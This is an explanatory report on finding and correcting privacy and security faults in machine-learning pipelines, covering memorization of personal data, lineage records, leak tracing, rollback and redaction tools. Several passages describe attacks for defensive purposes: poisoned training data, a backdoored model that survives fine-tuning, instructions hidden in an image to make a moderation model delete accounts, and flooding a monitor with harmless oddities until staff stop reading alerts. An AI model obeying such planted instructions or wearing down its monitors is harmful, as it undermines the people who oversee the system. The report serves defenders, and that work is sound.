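# Automated Detection and Correction of Privacy and Security Risks in Machine-Learning Pipelines

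## The parts of a machine-learning pipeline and the risks in each

A machine-learning pipeline consists of the steps that turn collected data into a running model and the code that joins them. These steps include gathering and cleaning the data, training the model, packaging it and serving it to users. A component is any part that a team can replace on its own, such as a dataset, a trained model, a software library, a prompt that instructs a model or a document store that a model searches. A fault in any component can expose personal data or give an outsider access to the system. Because pipelines are large and change often, teams increasingly use software to find these faults and sometimes to fix them.

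A fault in a machine-learning pipeline often appears far from its cause. When a chatbot recites a stranger's phone number, the fault appears at the end of the pipeline, but the number may have entered at the start, in a file someone uploaded a year earlier. Much of the work is tracing such faults back to their causes.

### A support assistant, step by step

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. Its engineers download a language model that someone else trained, then train it further (fine-tune it) on years of support tickets, the written exchanges between customers and staff. They save the fine-tuned model to a file, write a program that runs it, and put the program on the company's website.

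*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, divides a machine-learning pipeline into nine stages: planning, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous integration (automatic merging and testing of changes), continuous deployment, continuous training, serving and monitoring. The stages form a loop because the pipeline retrains the assistant on new tickets as they arrive.

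The first problem is in the tickets, which customers sign with names and phone numbers and sometimes paste passwords into. In August 2025, an intruder copied the text of support cases at Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. Cloudflare does not ask customers for secrets, but it found 104 API tokens, strings of characters that let a program act on an account, in the stolen text (Cloudflare, 2025). Anyone who fine-tuned a model on that text would also have trained it on the tokens.

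Tickets also come from outside, so an attacker can submit one as easily as a customer can. Training examples planted to change a model's behavior are called poisoned data. In one OpenSSF scenario, an attacker adds forged messages to a spam filter's training set, and the filter then lets phishing mail through. In another, an insider edits only the configuration file that sets how much data comes from each source, changing an even split to 70 to 30 in favor of the less trustworthy one. The records themselves are unchanged, so they still pass their checks.

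The downloaded model can contain a backdoor even if the tickets are clean. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. OpenSSF describes an attacker who alters a well-known model and publishes the copy on a public site, where other teams download it and fine-tune it for their own tasks. The backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning adds the risk that a model will memorize particular training records, even when its task doesn't call for personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Names appeared in the input text but never in the text the models had to produce. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens (words or word fragments) that came just before a name in the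 records and looked at how it continued. A version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters produced names from the dataset 945 times before fine-tuning and 4,803 times after.

The 945 came from a model that had never seen these records, so it presumably hit names in them by guessing common ones. When the researchers took the model's likeliest continuation and counted only the exact name that belonged in that spot, they got 6 both before and after the model had seen the records. The model seems to have learned which names occur in the records far more than which name goes where. This leak is weaker than the jump to 4,803 suggests, but a hospital would still be unlikely to accept it.

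A trained model file consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but some formats, including Python's pickle, can also run code when a program loads them. Opening a stranger's model can therefore mean running the stranger's code. Tampering remains a risk even with a safe format. OpenSSF considers an attacker who gains access to the store of finished models and replaces a tested model with a corrupted one, which the pipeline then deploys automatically.

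The program around the model has the ordinary security risks of software. It depends on libraries that other people maintain, and one of these may have a known vulnerability or be malicious. OpenSSF gives the example of a charting library that a data scientist installs to watch training progress, but that also sends the training data elsewhere. The program also needs passwords and keys to reach the ticket database and the cloud servers. Engineers sometimes leave these in the code, where anyone who can read it can use them.

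Once the assistant is deployed, strangers can question it as often as they like. Some will try to make it misbehave, and others may attempt membership inference, which means using its answers to judge whether a given person's record was in the training data.

### Privacy risk and security risk

The risks in that list are of two kinds. A privacy risk is the chance that someone learns something about a person that they should not. A security risk is the chance that someone changes or misuses the system. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals into disrupting access to a model, making it give wrong output, and learning about its training data. The first two goals concern security, and the third concerns privacy.

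Privacy risks can also arise without an attacker. In NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, cybersecurity means protection against unauthorized activity, while privacy covers risks to individuals from any processing of their data, from collection to disposal, so good security helps protect privacy but doesn't guarantee it. Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025), in *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, draft guidance for organizations, give the example of smart electricity meters, whose detailed readings could reveal what people did inside their homes even though the meters worked as designed and nobody broke into them.

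Fine-tuning a support assistant on real customer conversations can make it worse at judging when to share someone's details. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 3,000 examples from a set of such conversations. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant holds a person's details and must judge whether passing them on is appropriate. Accuracy fell by 17.1% and 18.9% relative to the original models. Scores on a benchmark of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and general knowledge held steady or improved, so a team that ran only the usual tests would have missed the problem.

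Training on school mathematics problems made almost no difference (1.7%), so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. A controlled experiment suggests that the cause is learning to use personal data without permission. Goel and colleagues trained one set of models to draw on a user's emails and files without asking, and another set to handle the same requests but ask first. The first set lost 70.2% of its accuracy on average, and the second less than 1.5%. Both were learning to be useful office assistants, and neither training set contained a privacy violation. The leaked details come from information the assistant can access at the time, not from memorized training data.

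Many faults are both privacy and security risks, and an exposed credential is the clearest example. An intruder entered Cloudflare's support system with a stolen credential belonging to Salesloft Drift, a third-party chatbot that had access to the system. The credential gave the intruder access to customers' email addresses and phone numbers, and to tokens that customers had pasted into their support tickets. The intruder could have used the tokens to act on those customers' accounts. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) reports that IBM researchers found both risks on commercial platforms for building models, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI. An attacker with valid credentials could poison the training data on these platforms and steal both the data and the model.

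When a fault exposes both credentials and personal data, the two need different remedies. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens, which made the stolen copies useless, but it could do nothing comparable for the phone numbers.

### What a system can change, and in what order

An automated system that finds a fault can modify the dataset, the model or the project, meaning the code, configuration, dependencies and credentials around the model. In the dataset, it can delete a record or mask the personal details in it. It can also retrain the model, adjust its weights, rebuild the file that holds it or substitute a clean model.

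A fix made in the wrong place leaves the risk unchanged. If an assistant has learned a customer's password from support tickets, deleting the password from the tickets does not remove it from the assistant. Retraining the assistant on the cleaned tickets would probably work, at some expense. Changing the password takes almost no effort and makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies nobody knows about. A customer's home address can't be changed this way, so it has to be removed from both the dataset and the model.

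Some faults are best prevented outside the model. According to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, many security properties cannot be achieved in the model alone, because trained models are unreliable components. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an image to trick a content-moderation model into deleting user accounts. More training may make this attack harder, but if the model has no permission to delete accounts, the attack will fail regardless of the model's output.

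The work is to detect a problem, trace its cause, correct it and check the result, in that order. Suppose a filter on an assistant's replies detects a phone number that belongs to another customer. The detection alone does not show the cause. The assistant may have memorized the number in training, it may have just looked the number up in a document store that it should not be able to read, or a bug may have mixed up two conversations. Tracing shows which of these happened, and the correction depends on the answer. A memorized number calls for retraining, a wrongly accessible document store for a change of access rights, and a bug for a repair to the code. Someone must then check that the number no longer comes out and that the assistant still answers questions properly.

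Tracing depends on records kept beforehand. OpenSSF recommends a tool called GUAC, which stores the links between datasets, models and software as a graph. A team can follow the links backwards from a bad prediction to the dataset behind it, or forwards from a dataset found to be malicious to every model that needs retraining.

Cloudflare's response roughly followed the sequence, with two differences. It learned of the theft from the vendors Salesforce and Salesloft six days later, rather than detecting it itself. It also cut off the chatbot's access before anyone knew the full extent of the theft. This was containment, a quick and reversible measure that limits harm while the cause remains. Investigators then reconstructed the theft from leftover logs because the intruder had deleted the main trace. The company scanned the stolen text for secrets, replaced the tokens it found, checked for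 suspicious use of them and saw none, and notified the affected customers.

### From software checks to machine-learning checks

Ordinary software went through this first. In DevOps, developers and operators work as one team and release changes quickly through automated builds. At first, security checks still came at the end, so flaws from early in development could remain until release. DevSecOps moved the checks earlier, and code changes now trigger automatic scans for risky code patterns and libraries with known vulnerabilities.

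OpenSSF's white paper applies the same idea to data and models under the name MLSecOps. In a post introducing the paper, Evans and Shorov (2025) describe a gap between the pace of machine learning and the security practice around it. Part of the gap is that existing tools miss risks specific to machine learning. A code scanner will catch a call to `eval()`, which runs text as code, but its usual rules may miss an unsafe way of saving a model. Library scanners don't check model weights or where training data came from.

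Retraining adds to these risks. Unlike ordinary software, the support assistant changes without anyone editing its code whenever the pipeline retrains it on new tickets. A cleaned dataset can fill up with passwords again by the following week, and people cannot review every round by hand. OpenSSF recommends building automatic checks into the training pipeline, keeping every version of the model and being ready to go back to an earlier one.

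That seems right, but the attacks in the white paper are scenarios, and it lists dozens of tools without giving their error rates. OpenSSF concedes that many defenses in this field are only probabilistic, which makes them weak against an attacker who can try many times. A team therefore has to measure how often a given tool is right.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose the company runs a scanner over 10,000 tickets to find passwords and other secrets, and 100 of the tickets contain one.

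| | Contains a secret | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real cases, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

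A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2% false-positive rate even though more than two in three alerts would be false. Harmless tickets outnumber tickets with secrets 99 to 1, so the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the secrets the scanner finds. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tickets held secrets, the scanner's precision would be 83% with the same recall and false-positive rate. Precision measured on one company's data is therefore a poor guide to precision on another's.

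The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. If the system only masks a few characters in a training set, the 198 needless maskings matter much less than the 10 missed secrets. If every alert halts a release or needs a person to review it, false alarms cause delays or waste staff time, and attackers can also exploit them. OpenSSF describes an attacker who sends a monitoring system odd but harmless inputs until the staff stop reading its alerts.

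Recall is the hardest of the three to measure in practice, because the 10 missed tickets are among the 9,712 that the scanner passed, and nobody has a reason to open them. To estimate recall, a team needs a sample in which people have marked every secret by hand. Cloudflare's figure of 104 tokens covers only those its scan found, not any it may have missed.

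## Finding what is deployed, tracing a risk and containing it

A scanner checks only the components someone points it at. Suppose the company with the support assistant has replaced its model several times this year, and the marketing team runs a copy of an earlier version on its own server to draft emails. When a phone number leaks, the company needs to know that this copy exists and which tickets it was trained on. Nobody is likely to remember this, so software has to record it.

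### An inventory and a bill of materials

An inventory of running services can draw on the log kept by the platform that starts the company's services and on a network scan, which finds whatever is answering requests at that moment. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, which defines one of the two main formats for listing components, uses "operations" for a list of what is running and "discovery" for a list that comes from observing the network. The marketing team's copy would appear in the discovery list but not in the operations list.

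To trace where a component came from, which an inventory does not explain, engineers borrowed the bill of materials, a list of a product's parts, from manufacturing. A software bill of materials lists libraries and their versions, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The CycloneDX standard comes from OWASP, a software-security community, and its main rival, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as similar in core abilities. Companies tend to prefer SPDX for licensing and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks.

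CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example entry for version 2.0 of a fictional text-to-speech model. The `ancestors` field names the base model, version 0.9.0 of a phoneme predictor, and the `datasets` field points to a separate entry for the training data. Other fields hold the model's task, architecture, error rate and known limitations. The dataset's entry includes a web address but lists the version only as "SNAPSHOT", so someone tracing a fault couldn't tell from the version which snapshot was used.

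The group that extended SPDX to AI considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, who took part, the group put adoption ahead of completeness and required only five fields for a model and six for a dataset. One of the 36 fields, *useSensitivePersonalInformation*, records whether a model used sensitive personal information, such as addresses or biometric data, in training or could use it when run. Because the field describes the model as a whole, it can help a team decide which models to examine first, but not identify whose information a model contains.

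A record also has to stay attached to the right file, since names like "support-model-final" get reused. The scheme in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) therefore includes a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so comparing hashes would reveal whether an attacker had swapped a tested model for a corrupted one, provided the attacker could not edit the record too.

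### The lineage graph

Joining these records produces a lineage graph, the kind of map that the GUAC tool stores. For the support assistant it might look like this:

```
support assistant (running)
├── model file, with its hash
│   └── fine-tuned model, version 7
│       ├── base model, from an outside supplier
│       ├── support tickets, January to June export
│       └── training code and its libraries
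├── prompt, version 12
└── retrieval store, index built on 3 November
```

A search upwards from the ticket export would also find the marketing team's copy, but only if somebody has recorded it. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents the next version of SPDX as a graph of this kind that can still export flat files. It has 76 types of link, up from 59.

The best time to record a link is when the pipeline creates it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a tool that writes the bill of materials during training, because mainstream training platforms are designed more for flexibility than for checking afterwards which data and code a run used. Other tools gather what they can from existing files. Pitloom, which appeared in SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) in October, extracts details from model files and Python projects. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes a generator that works on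 top of MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, and combines fixed rules with language models.

A language model can fill in a field wrongly, so it matters which entries came from one. CycloneDX has an optional `citations` field that records who or what supplied an entry, and an optional `compositions` field where the author can declare whether a list is complete.

### What the records leave out

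The company can document its own tickets and training code, but it depends on the supplier for information about the base model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, measured how much suppliers disclose on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They ran OWASP's free AI bill of materials generator on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each record out of 100 for completeness. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

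Every record had all the fields that CycloneDX requires. At the top level, though, these are only the name of the format and the version of its specification, so a valid record can be nearly empty. Only 39.35% of the records named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text.

The fields for training information and for sensitive personal information were empty in all 97,940 records. Suppliers probably disclose more than this suggests, because the generator most likely never fills those fields, and some publishers may describe their training in prose on the model's page. An automated system that reads only the record would still miss those descriptions.

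The support assistant's lineage graph therefore probably ends at the base model. If a phone number came from the supplier's training data, the company will have to infer that from how the model behaves.

### The control loop and its gates

Collecting these records is one part of an older plan for software that manages itself. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) argued that computer systems were becoming too complex to manage by hand. They proposed attaching a manager program to each component to monitor it, analyze the observations, plan a change and execute it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. Engineers now call this loop MAPE-K, from the initials, and *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) treats it as the field's reference design.

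In a machine-learning pipeline, monitoring covers the assistant's replies and logs, and analysis includes tracing a risk back to its cause. Planning means choosing a correction, and execution might mean changing an access right or replacing a model. The shared knowledge includes the lineage graph and the company's policies.

Kephart and Chess illustrated the idea with an imaginary accounting system that installs five new modules. Minutes later, tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. To find the cause, a diagnostic program combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, and infers that one of the three caused the errors. It sends a report to a developer, who fixes the module. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually, with such systems at first only gathering information, later suggesting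 actions, and eventually making minor decisions themselves. How much a system should do without review depends on how much harm a wrong action would do.

The loop acts on policies, which people write as goals and software must turn into specific actions. In a pipeline, the result is often a gate, an automatic check that a change must pass before it moves on. The OpenSSF white paper that Evans and Shorov introduced places such checks throughout merging, testing and release.

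Suppose the company's policy is that no model trained on customer data goes live without a privacy test. A program can't apply that sentence as it stands, so an engineer might translate it as follows:

1. Look up the model's datasets in the lineage graph.
2. If any of them has the label "personal data", look for a privacy test report with the same hash as the model file.
3. If there is no such report, or the leak rate in it exceeds the limit, stop the release and notify the model's owner.

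The first step is the weak point because the dataset field may be blank. If the gate treats a blank as "no personal data", the worst-documented models pass most easily. If it treats a blank as a failure, it would reject about 61% of the models that Erfan and colleagues examined. Failure is the safer default, but it gives people a reason to type anything into the field. A gate that only required a description would have passed almost all of those models, including ones with placeholder text.

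Some systems write their own policies. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), one program checks a model's prompts and replies for violations. When it finds one, a second program writes a new defensive rule, and a third enforces it from then on. The response is quick, but a badly written rule would affect every later conversation it matched.

### Tracing a phone number

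In the earlier example of a reply that contains another customer's phone number, the number may have come from a document in the retrieval store, a logged conversation, the prompt or the model's weights. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) groups these into two sources. The first is memorized training data, which comes from the weights. The second is supplied context, which is everything the model receives with the request (retrieved passages, conversation history and the prompt).

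The team starts with the exact text the model received before it wrote the reply. They search it for the number, ignoring spaces and punctuation so that differently formatted copies still match. If the number is there, its position shows which part of the context supplied it. Sometimes the investigation ends here because the search shows that the customer typed the number earlier and the assistant only repeated it.

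Even when the number is found in the context, the weights may also contain it, because the company fine-tuned the model on its support tickets and the same tickets may be in the retrieval store. The team therefore masks the number wherever it occurs in the context, changes nothing else and runs the request again. If the number no longer appears in the output, the context was the source. If it still appears, the weights contain it too, and the company has to correct both sources.

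When a leaked number was never in the context, it is better to test the model with retrieval running on passages that don't contain the number than with retrieval switched off. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that retrieval brings out some memorized items that the model does not produce without it, so questioning the model alone can miss the leak. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* uses the same design on a larger scale. Its models' training data included Enron emails, while the retrieval store held a separate collection of text with none of the target details, so any target that came out had to come from the weights.

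One clean run proves little, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the number turns up in 5% of replies, a team that runs the request 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. It would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The team should first repeat the customer's exact wording, then try other cues to judge how urgent the problem is. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) sorts memorization by the cue that triggers it. The cue may be the text that came just before the phone number in training, a related detail such as the owner's name, or a general request to list phone numbers. A leak triggered by a general request is the most alarming, since a stranger could make that request without knowing anything about the person.

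| Source | Result of the test | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | The number is in a retrieved passage, and masking it there stops the leak | Restrict which documents the assistant can read, or remove the number from the document and rebuild the search index |
| Logged conversation | The number is in the conversation history, and masking it there stops the leak | Repair the code that keeps customers' conversations apart, and delete the misplaced history |
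| Prompt | The number is in the standing instructions, perhaps in a sample reply copied from a real ticket | Edit the prompt in every service that uses it |
| Model's weights | The number appears even when the context does not contain it | Remove it from the tickets and retrain, or use unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the record |

When no run reproduces the number, the team can search the ticket export that the lineage graph points to. If the number is there, memorization remains a reasonable suspicion. If it isn't, the more likely explanations are an incomplete log, a bug that delivered another customer's reply, or the base model's undisclosed training data. A model can guess a common surname, as the hospital experiment in the previous section suggested, but it is very unlikely to guess a particular ten-digit number.

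The procedure depends on a log of what the model received, and that log is another copy of customers' personal data. A company can mask each number in the log and add a hash of the original number, computed with a secret key. Investigators who hold the key can then search for a number they already know, while other readers see only the mask.

### Containing the leak

Tracing the source of a leak can take days, and the assistant may reveal the leaked number again in the meantime. Filtering the assistant's replies is a sensible first measure because it works whatever the source. If the team suspects the retrieval store, it can disable the search tool. The assistant will keep running but give vaguer answers.

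A limit on queries slows down someone who is trying to extract data. If one reply in 1,000 contains a phone number, an account limited to 50 requests a day would need 20 days on average to obtain one. The limit does not prevent a customer from receiving a stranger's number in reply to a first question, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

A program can redact personal data before the model call, after it, or both. Redacting before the call replaces the data in the context with placeholders, so the real values never reach the model's supplier or the logs. This also stops leaks from retrieved passages, conversation history and the prompt. It has no effect on a phone number memorized in the model's weights, because that number never passes through the input. Redacting after the call can catch that number, but it needs exceptions for the customer's own details and the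 company's helpline.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) compared four designs for redaction before the call. The test used 100 synthetic resumes, generated for the study, containing 900 personal details to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as skills, employers and cities. The simplest design used regular expressions (regex), patterns that match text with a fixed form, such as a phone number. Another used Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, which relies on a trained language-processing model to recognize names. The hybrid used Presidio for names and regex for almost everything else. The fast hybrid also used regex, but called the underlying model's name-recognition component directly, without Presidio. All four also searched for the resume owner's name, which the system already had.

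| Design | Recall | Business terms kept | Median time | 95th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms |

Saving time is a weak reason to rely on regex alone. In Yashwant and colleagues' comparison workload, the median call to a language model took 9,120 ms, and even Presidio added only 0.41% to that. They estimate that the fast hybrid would need around 135 ms for a document ten times as long, which is still only about 1.5% of the median call.

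The perfect recall is much less persuasive. Regex missed only 100 details, the name of the one reference on each resume. The generator drew those names from a list of five, so the entire gap between 88.9% and 100% depends on whether the other designs could recognize five names. A list of words for the name recognizer to ignore also helped produce the perfect score for business terms. The researchers added it after the recognizer took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. They acknowledge that the name pool is small and expect every design to miss some details in real text.

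Yashwant and colleagues recommend the fast hybrid as the default. If its model fails to load, they would fall back on regex, which leaks some names but is safer than skipping redaction, which leaks everything. A service could also refuse requests until the model loads. That leaks nothing, but customers get no answers. A company would have to decide in advance which failure it prefers.

### Why a filter leaves the number in the model

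An output filter changes only the text that leaves the assistant. The weights still hold the number, and the marketing team's copy, which has no filter, can still print it. Anyone who obtains the model file can query the model directly. A user might also get around the filter by having the model spell the number out in words, which a pattern for ten digits will not match.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* distinguishes memorization from leakage because two systems may have memorized the same items and still leak them at very different rates, depending on how people question them. A filter reduces leakage but doesn't change what the system has memorized. It can also hide the problem from the people who should be fixing it, so it should alert them each time it masks something.

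### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantining a component means blocking its use without deleting it, because investigators may still need it. The team uses the lineage graph to find what to quarantine. If the January to June ticket export contains the number, the team quarantines the export and every model trained on it. Blocking files by hash catches exact copies under other names but misses copies that someone has fine-tuned further, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. The team needs the graph to find those copies. It also has to pause scheduled retraining, or the pipeline may build version 8 from another copy of the same tickets.

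Rollback returns a service to an earlier version. It worked for the accounting system that Kephart and Chess imagined because the old version was sound. But if a phone number entered the tickets in January, every model trained on them since then may have memorized it, and going back from version 7 to version 6 could leave the leak in place. The right target is the last version trained before then, which may be too old to answer well.

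A rollback also puts an old model into a system that has since changed. The current prompt may refer to tools that the old model has never used. If the rollback includes the program that searches the retrieval store, the old version may be unable to read an index that the newer version built. Old project files can bring back a library vulnerability that the team has since patched. They may also contain an outdated password, which would prevent the assistant from reaching its ticket database.

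Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that quick recovery would be hard for components with a large amount of state, the data a program accumulates as it runs. They also suggested testing new components alongside established ones. The same precaution suits an old version that is about to be restored. The team can run it on copies of live requests, without sending its replies to customers, to see what breaks.

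Rolling back stored data can create a new privacy fault. A backup of the retrieval store from last month still contains records that customers have since asked the company to delete, and an automatic restore would make those records available to the assistant again. The company needs to keep its list of deletions outside the backup and reapply it before the restored store goes live.

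## Detecting and removing personal data and secrets in datasets

If a model has learned a phone number from exported tickets, rolling the model back leaves the number in the export, and the next round of training can teach it to the model again. To prevent this, software searches the tickets for personal details and secrets, then deletes or replaces them before training begins. The company must also revoke any working password or token the software finds.

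A customer support ticket might read "hi its dana, order 4417 never came, call me on 212-555-0142". A simple program can recognize the phone number by its fixed form. The name is harder to detect because names follow no such pattern, and this customer hasn't capitalized hers. A good detector would remove the name and phone number but keep the order number, which is harmless and which an assistant trained on these tickets may need as an example to learn how to answer.

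### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors use regular expressions. A pattern for US phone numbers matches groups of three, three and four digits, with optional punctuation between them. It checks only the format, so it also matches a ten-digit part number.

A checksum removes most of these false matches for some kinds of number. The Luhn formula determines the last digit of a payment card number from the others. To check a number, a program doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the number is valid, the sum is a multiple of 10. The sum is 30 for 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for testing. The check rejects 90% of random 16-digit numbers. Names, street addresses and phone numbers have no check digit.

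Pdf Tools' *Pattern recognizers*, the manual for a commercial redaction product, describes a typical order of steps. The program matches the pattern, checks the format, and then verifies the checksum if there is one. If the checksum fails, the program either rejects the match or lowers its confidence score. Nearby words can raise the score, so "call me on" before Dana's ten digits might raise theirs.

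Patterns for detecting personal data often fail outside the country they were written for. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRvL* that UK phone numbers have a different format from US ones and need their own pattern. A company with customers in 40 countries therefore has many patterns to maintain.

### Named-entity recognition and Presidio

Pattern matching cannot distinguish the name "Will" from the verb "will". Named-entity recognition handles such cases with a model that classifies each word using the words around it. The model is trained on text in which people have labeled the names, places and organizations, and it works best on text that resembles this training data. Garza and colleagues report that a recognizer trained on English did poorly on Spanish.

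Presidio, which is open source, combines patterns with named-entity recognition. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it works roughly as follows:

1. A language-processing model splits the text into words, finds their base forms and marks likely names and places.
2. A set of recognizers searches the text, each for its own kind of detail. Some use patterns and others use the model's output.
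3. Each recognizer reports what it found, where, and with what confidence score.
4. A further step raises the score if a related word, such as "phone", stands nearby.

A second module then changes the text. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* explains that when one recognizer has marked a first name and another the full name, the module changes the full name, even if that match has a lower score. Users can add their own recognizers, a list of terms to always flag and a list of terms to ignore. Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* warns that recognizers are likely to produce both false positives and false negatives, and advises testing each one on representative data before using it.

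### Privacy Filter, a token classifier

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels every token in a text as personal or not. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), the company first trained a small language model to predict the next token, as it would for a chatbot. It then replaced the output layer with one that assigns labels, and changed the model to use the text on both sides of each token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, so it can run on a laptop, and a company can filter its text without sending it elsewhere.

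The model detects eight categories of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The first six cover only details that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience. The model classifies each token as ordinary text or as the beginning, middle, end, or whole of a detail in one of the eight categories, which gives 33 classes (8 × 4 + 1).

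For each token, the model gives every class a probability. Taking the likeliest class for each token separately can produce nonsense, as these invented probabilities for the name "Ben Morgan" show:

| Token | Begins a name | Whole name | Ends a name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The most likely classes are "begins a name" for "Ben" and "ordinary text" for "Morgan", but this combination is invalid because a name that begins must also end. Privacy Filter therefore scores whole sequences and considers only valid ones. Labeling the two tokens as the beginning and end of a name scores 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. Labeling "Ben" as a whole name and "Morgan" as ordinary text scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The first sequence scores higher, so the model masks both words. A long text has too many possible sequences to list, so the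 model uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves from token to token and keeps only the best sequence ending in each class.

Six settings adjust the scores for moves such as starting a detail, continuing one, or staying in ordinary text. If a user raises the score for staying in ordinary text by a fifth, the sequence that treats both "Morgan" and "lives" as ordinary text in "Ben Morgan lives" now scores 0.24. This is higher than the 0.225 for the sequence that redacts "Morgan", so the surname stays in. Settings that favor ordinary text therefore raise precision but lower recall. Adjusting them in the opposite direction produces more and longer redactions, which raises recall.

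### What Privacy Filter's scores measure

On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text in six languages, OpenAI measured a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0%, for an F1 score of 96.0%. It also reports an F1 of 97.4% after correcting for errors in the benchmark. Many of the model's apparent false positives were real personal details that the benchmark's makers had failed to label, so OpenAI had GPT-5.4 review the apparent false positives and excluded about 10,000 of them. People checked 100 of those decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried the same review on details that the model had missed, but people agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The correction could therefore only raise the model's scores, though it added less than three points to precision.

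Secrets in program code were harder to identify. Recall was 96.5%, but precision was only 75%, so a quarter of the tokens the model flagged were not part of a labeled secret. OpenAI notes that the model can mistake hashes and sample passwords for real secrets.

OpenAI also tested how much the model depends on context. Its researchers generated short English examples in which a detail appeared alone, before a clue to its meaning (such as "This is my home landline number"), or after one.

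| Recall | No clue | Clue after the detail | Clue before the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 88.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Secrets | 36.1% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Addresses | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |

Even a person might not recognize a bare string of digits as a phone number. Such strings are common in support conversations, where an agent asks for a number and the customer types only the digits. A company should scan the whole conversation, because scanning each message separately removes the context that the agent's question provides. Even then, the context must be close to the number. In a further test, a speaker announced that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later, and recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

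Unusual formatting also makes details harder to detect. Recall was 67.4% for numbers spelled out in words and 63.1% for details containing extra spaces.

An outside evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), tested the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without fine-tuning. The model scored 0.855 out of 1 on synthetic text from the publisher of OpenAI's benchmark. On a customer-support dataset, which is closer to the tickets in question, it scored 0.596, still the best result of the systems compared. OpenAI's older and much larger GPT-4o did better on medical, legal and financial text. Email addresses were the easiest category to detect and names the hardest.

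Fine-tuning can make detection much more accurate. On a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, OpenAI raised the model's F1 score from 54.5% to 96.2% by training on a tenth of the available examples. Part of that gain came from learning the dataset's rules, which treat only information about the person asking the question as private. Users cannot redefine the model's categories at run time, so a company that wants different ones also has to fine-tune it.

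OpenAI says that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity and may miss, for example, uncommon names, initials, regional naming customs and new password formats. The company recommends keeping human review for medical, legal and financial text.

### One missed name is enough

A detector with 97% recall can still miss names in a large share of documents, because a document often contains many names. A single missed name can reveal who the document is about. Suppose a document contains 20 names and the detector finds each with probability 0.97. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of such documents would still contain at least one name.

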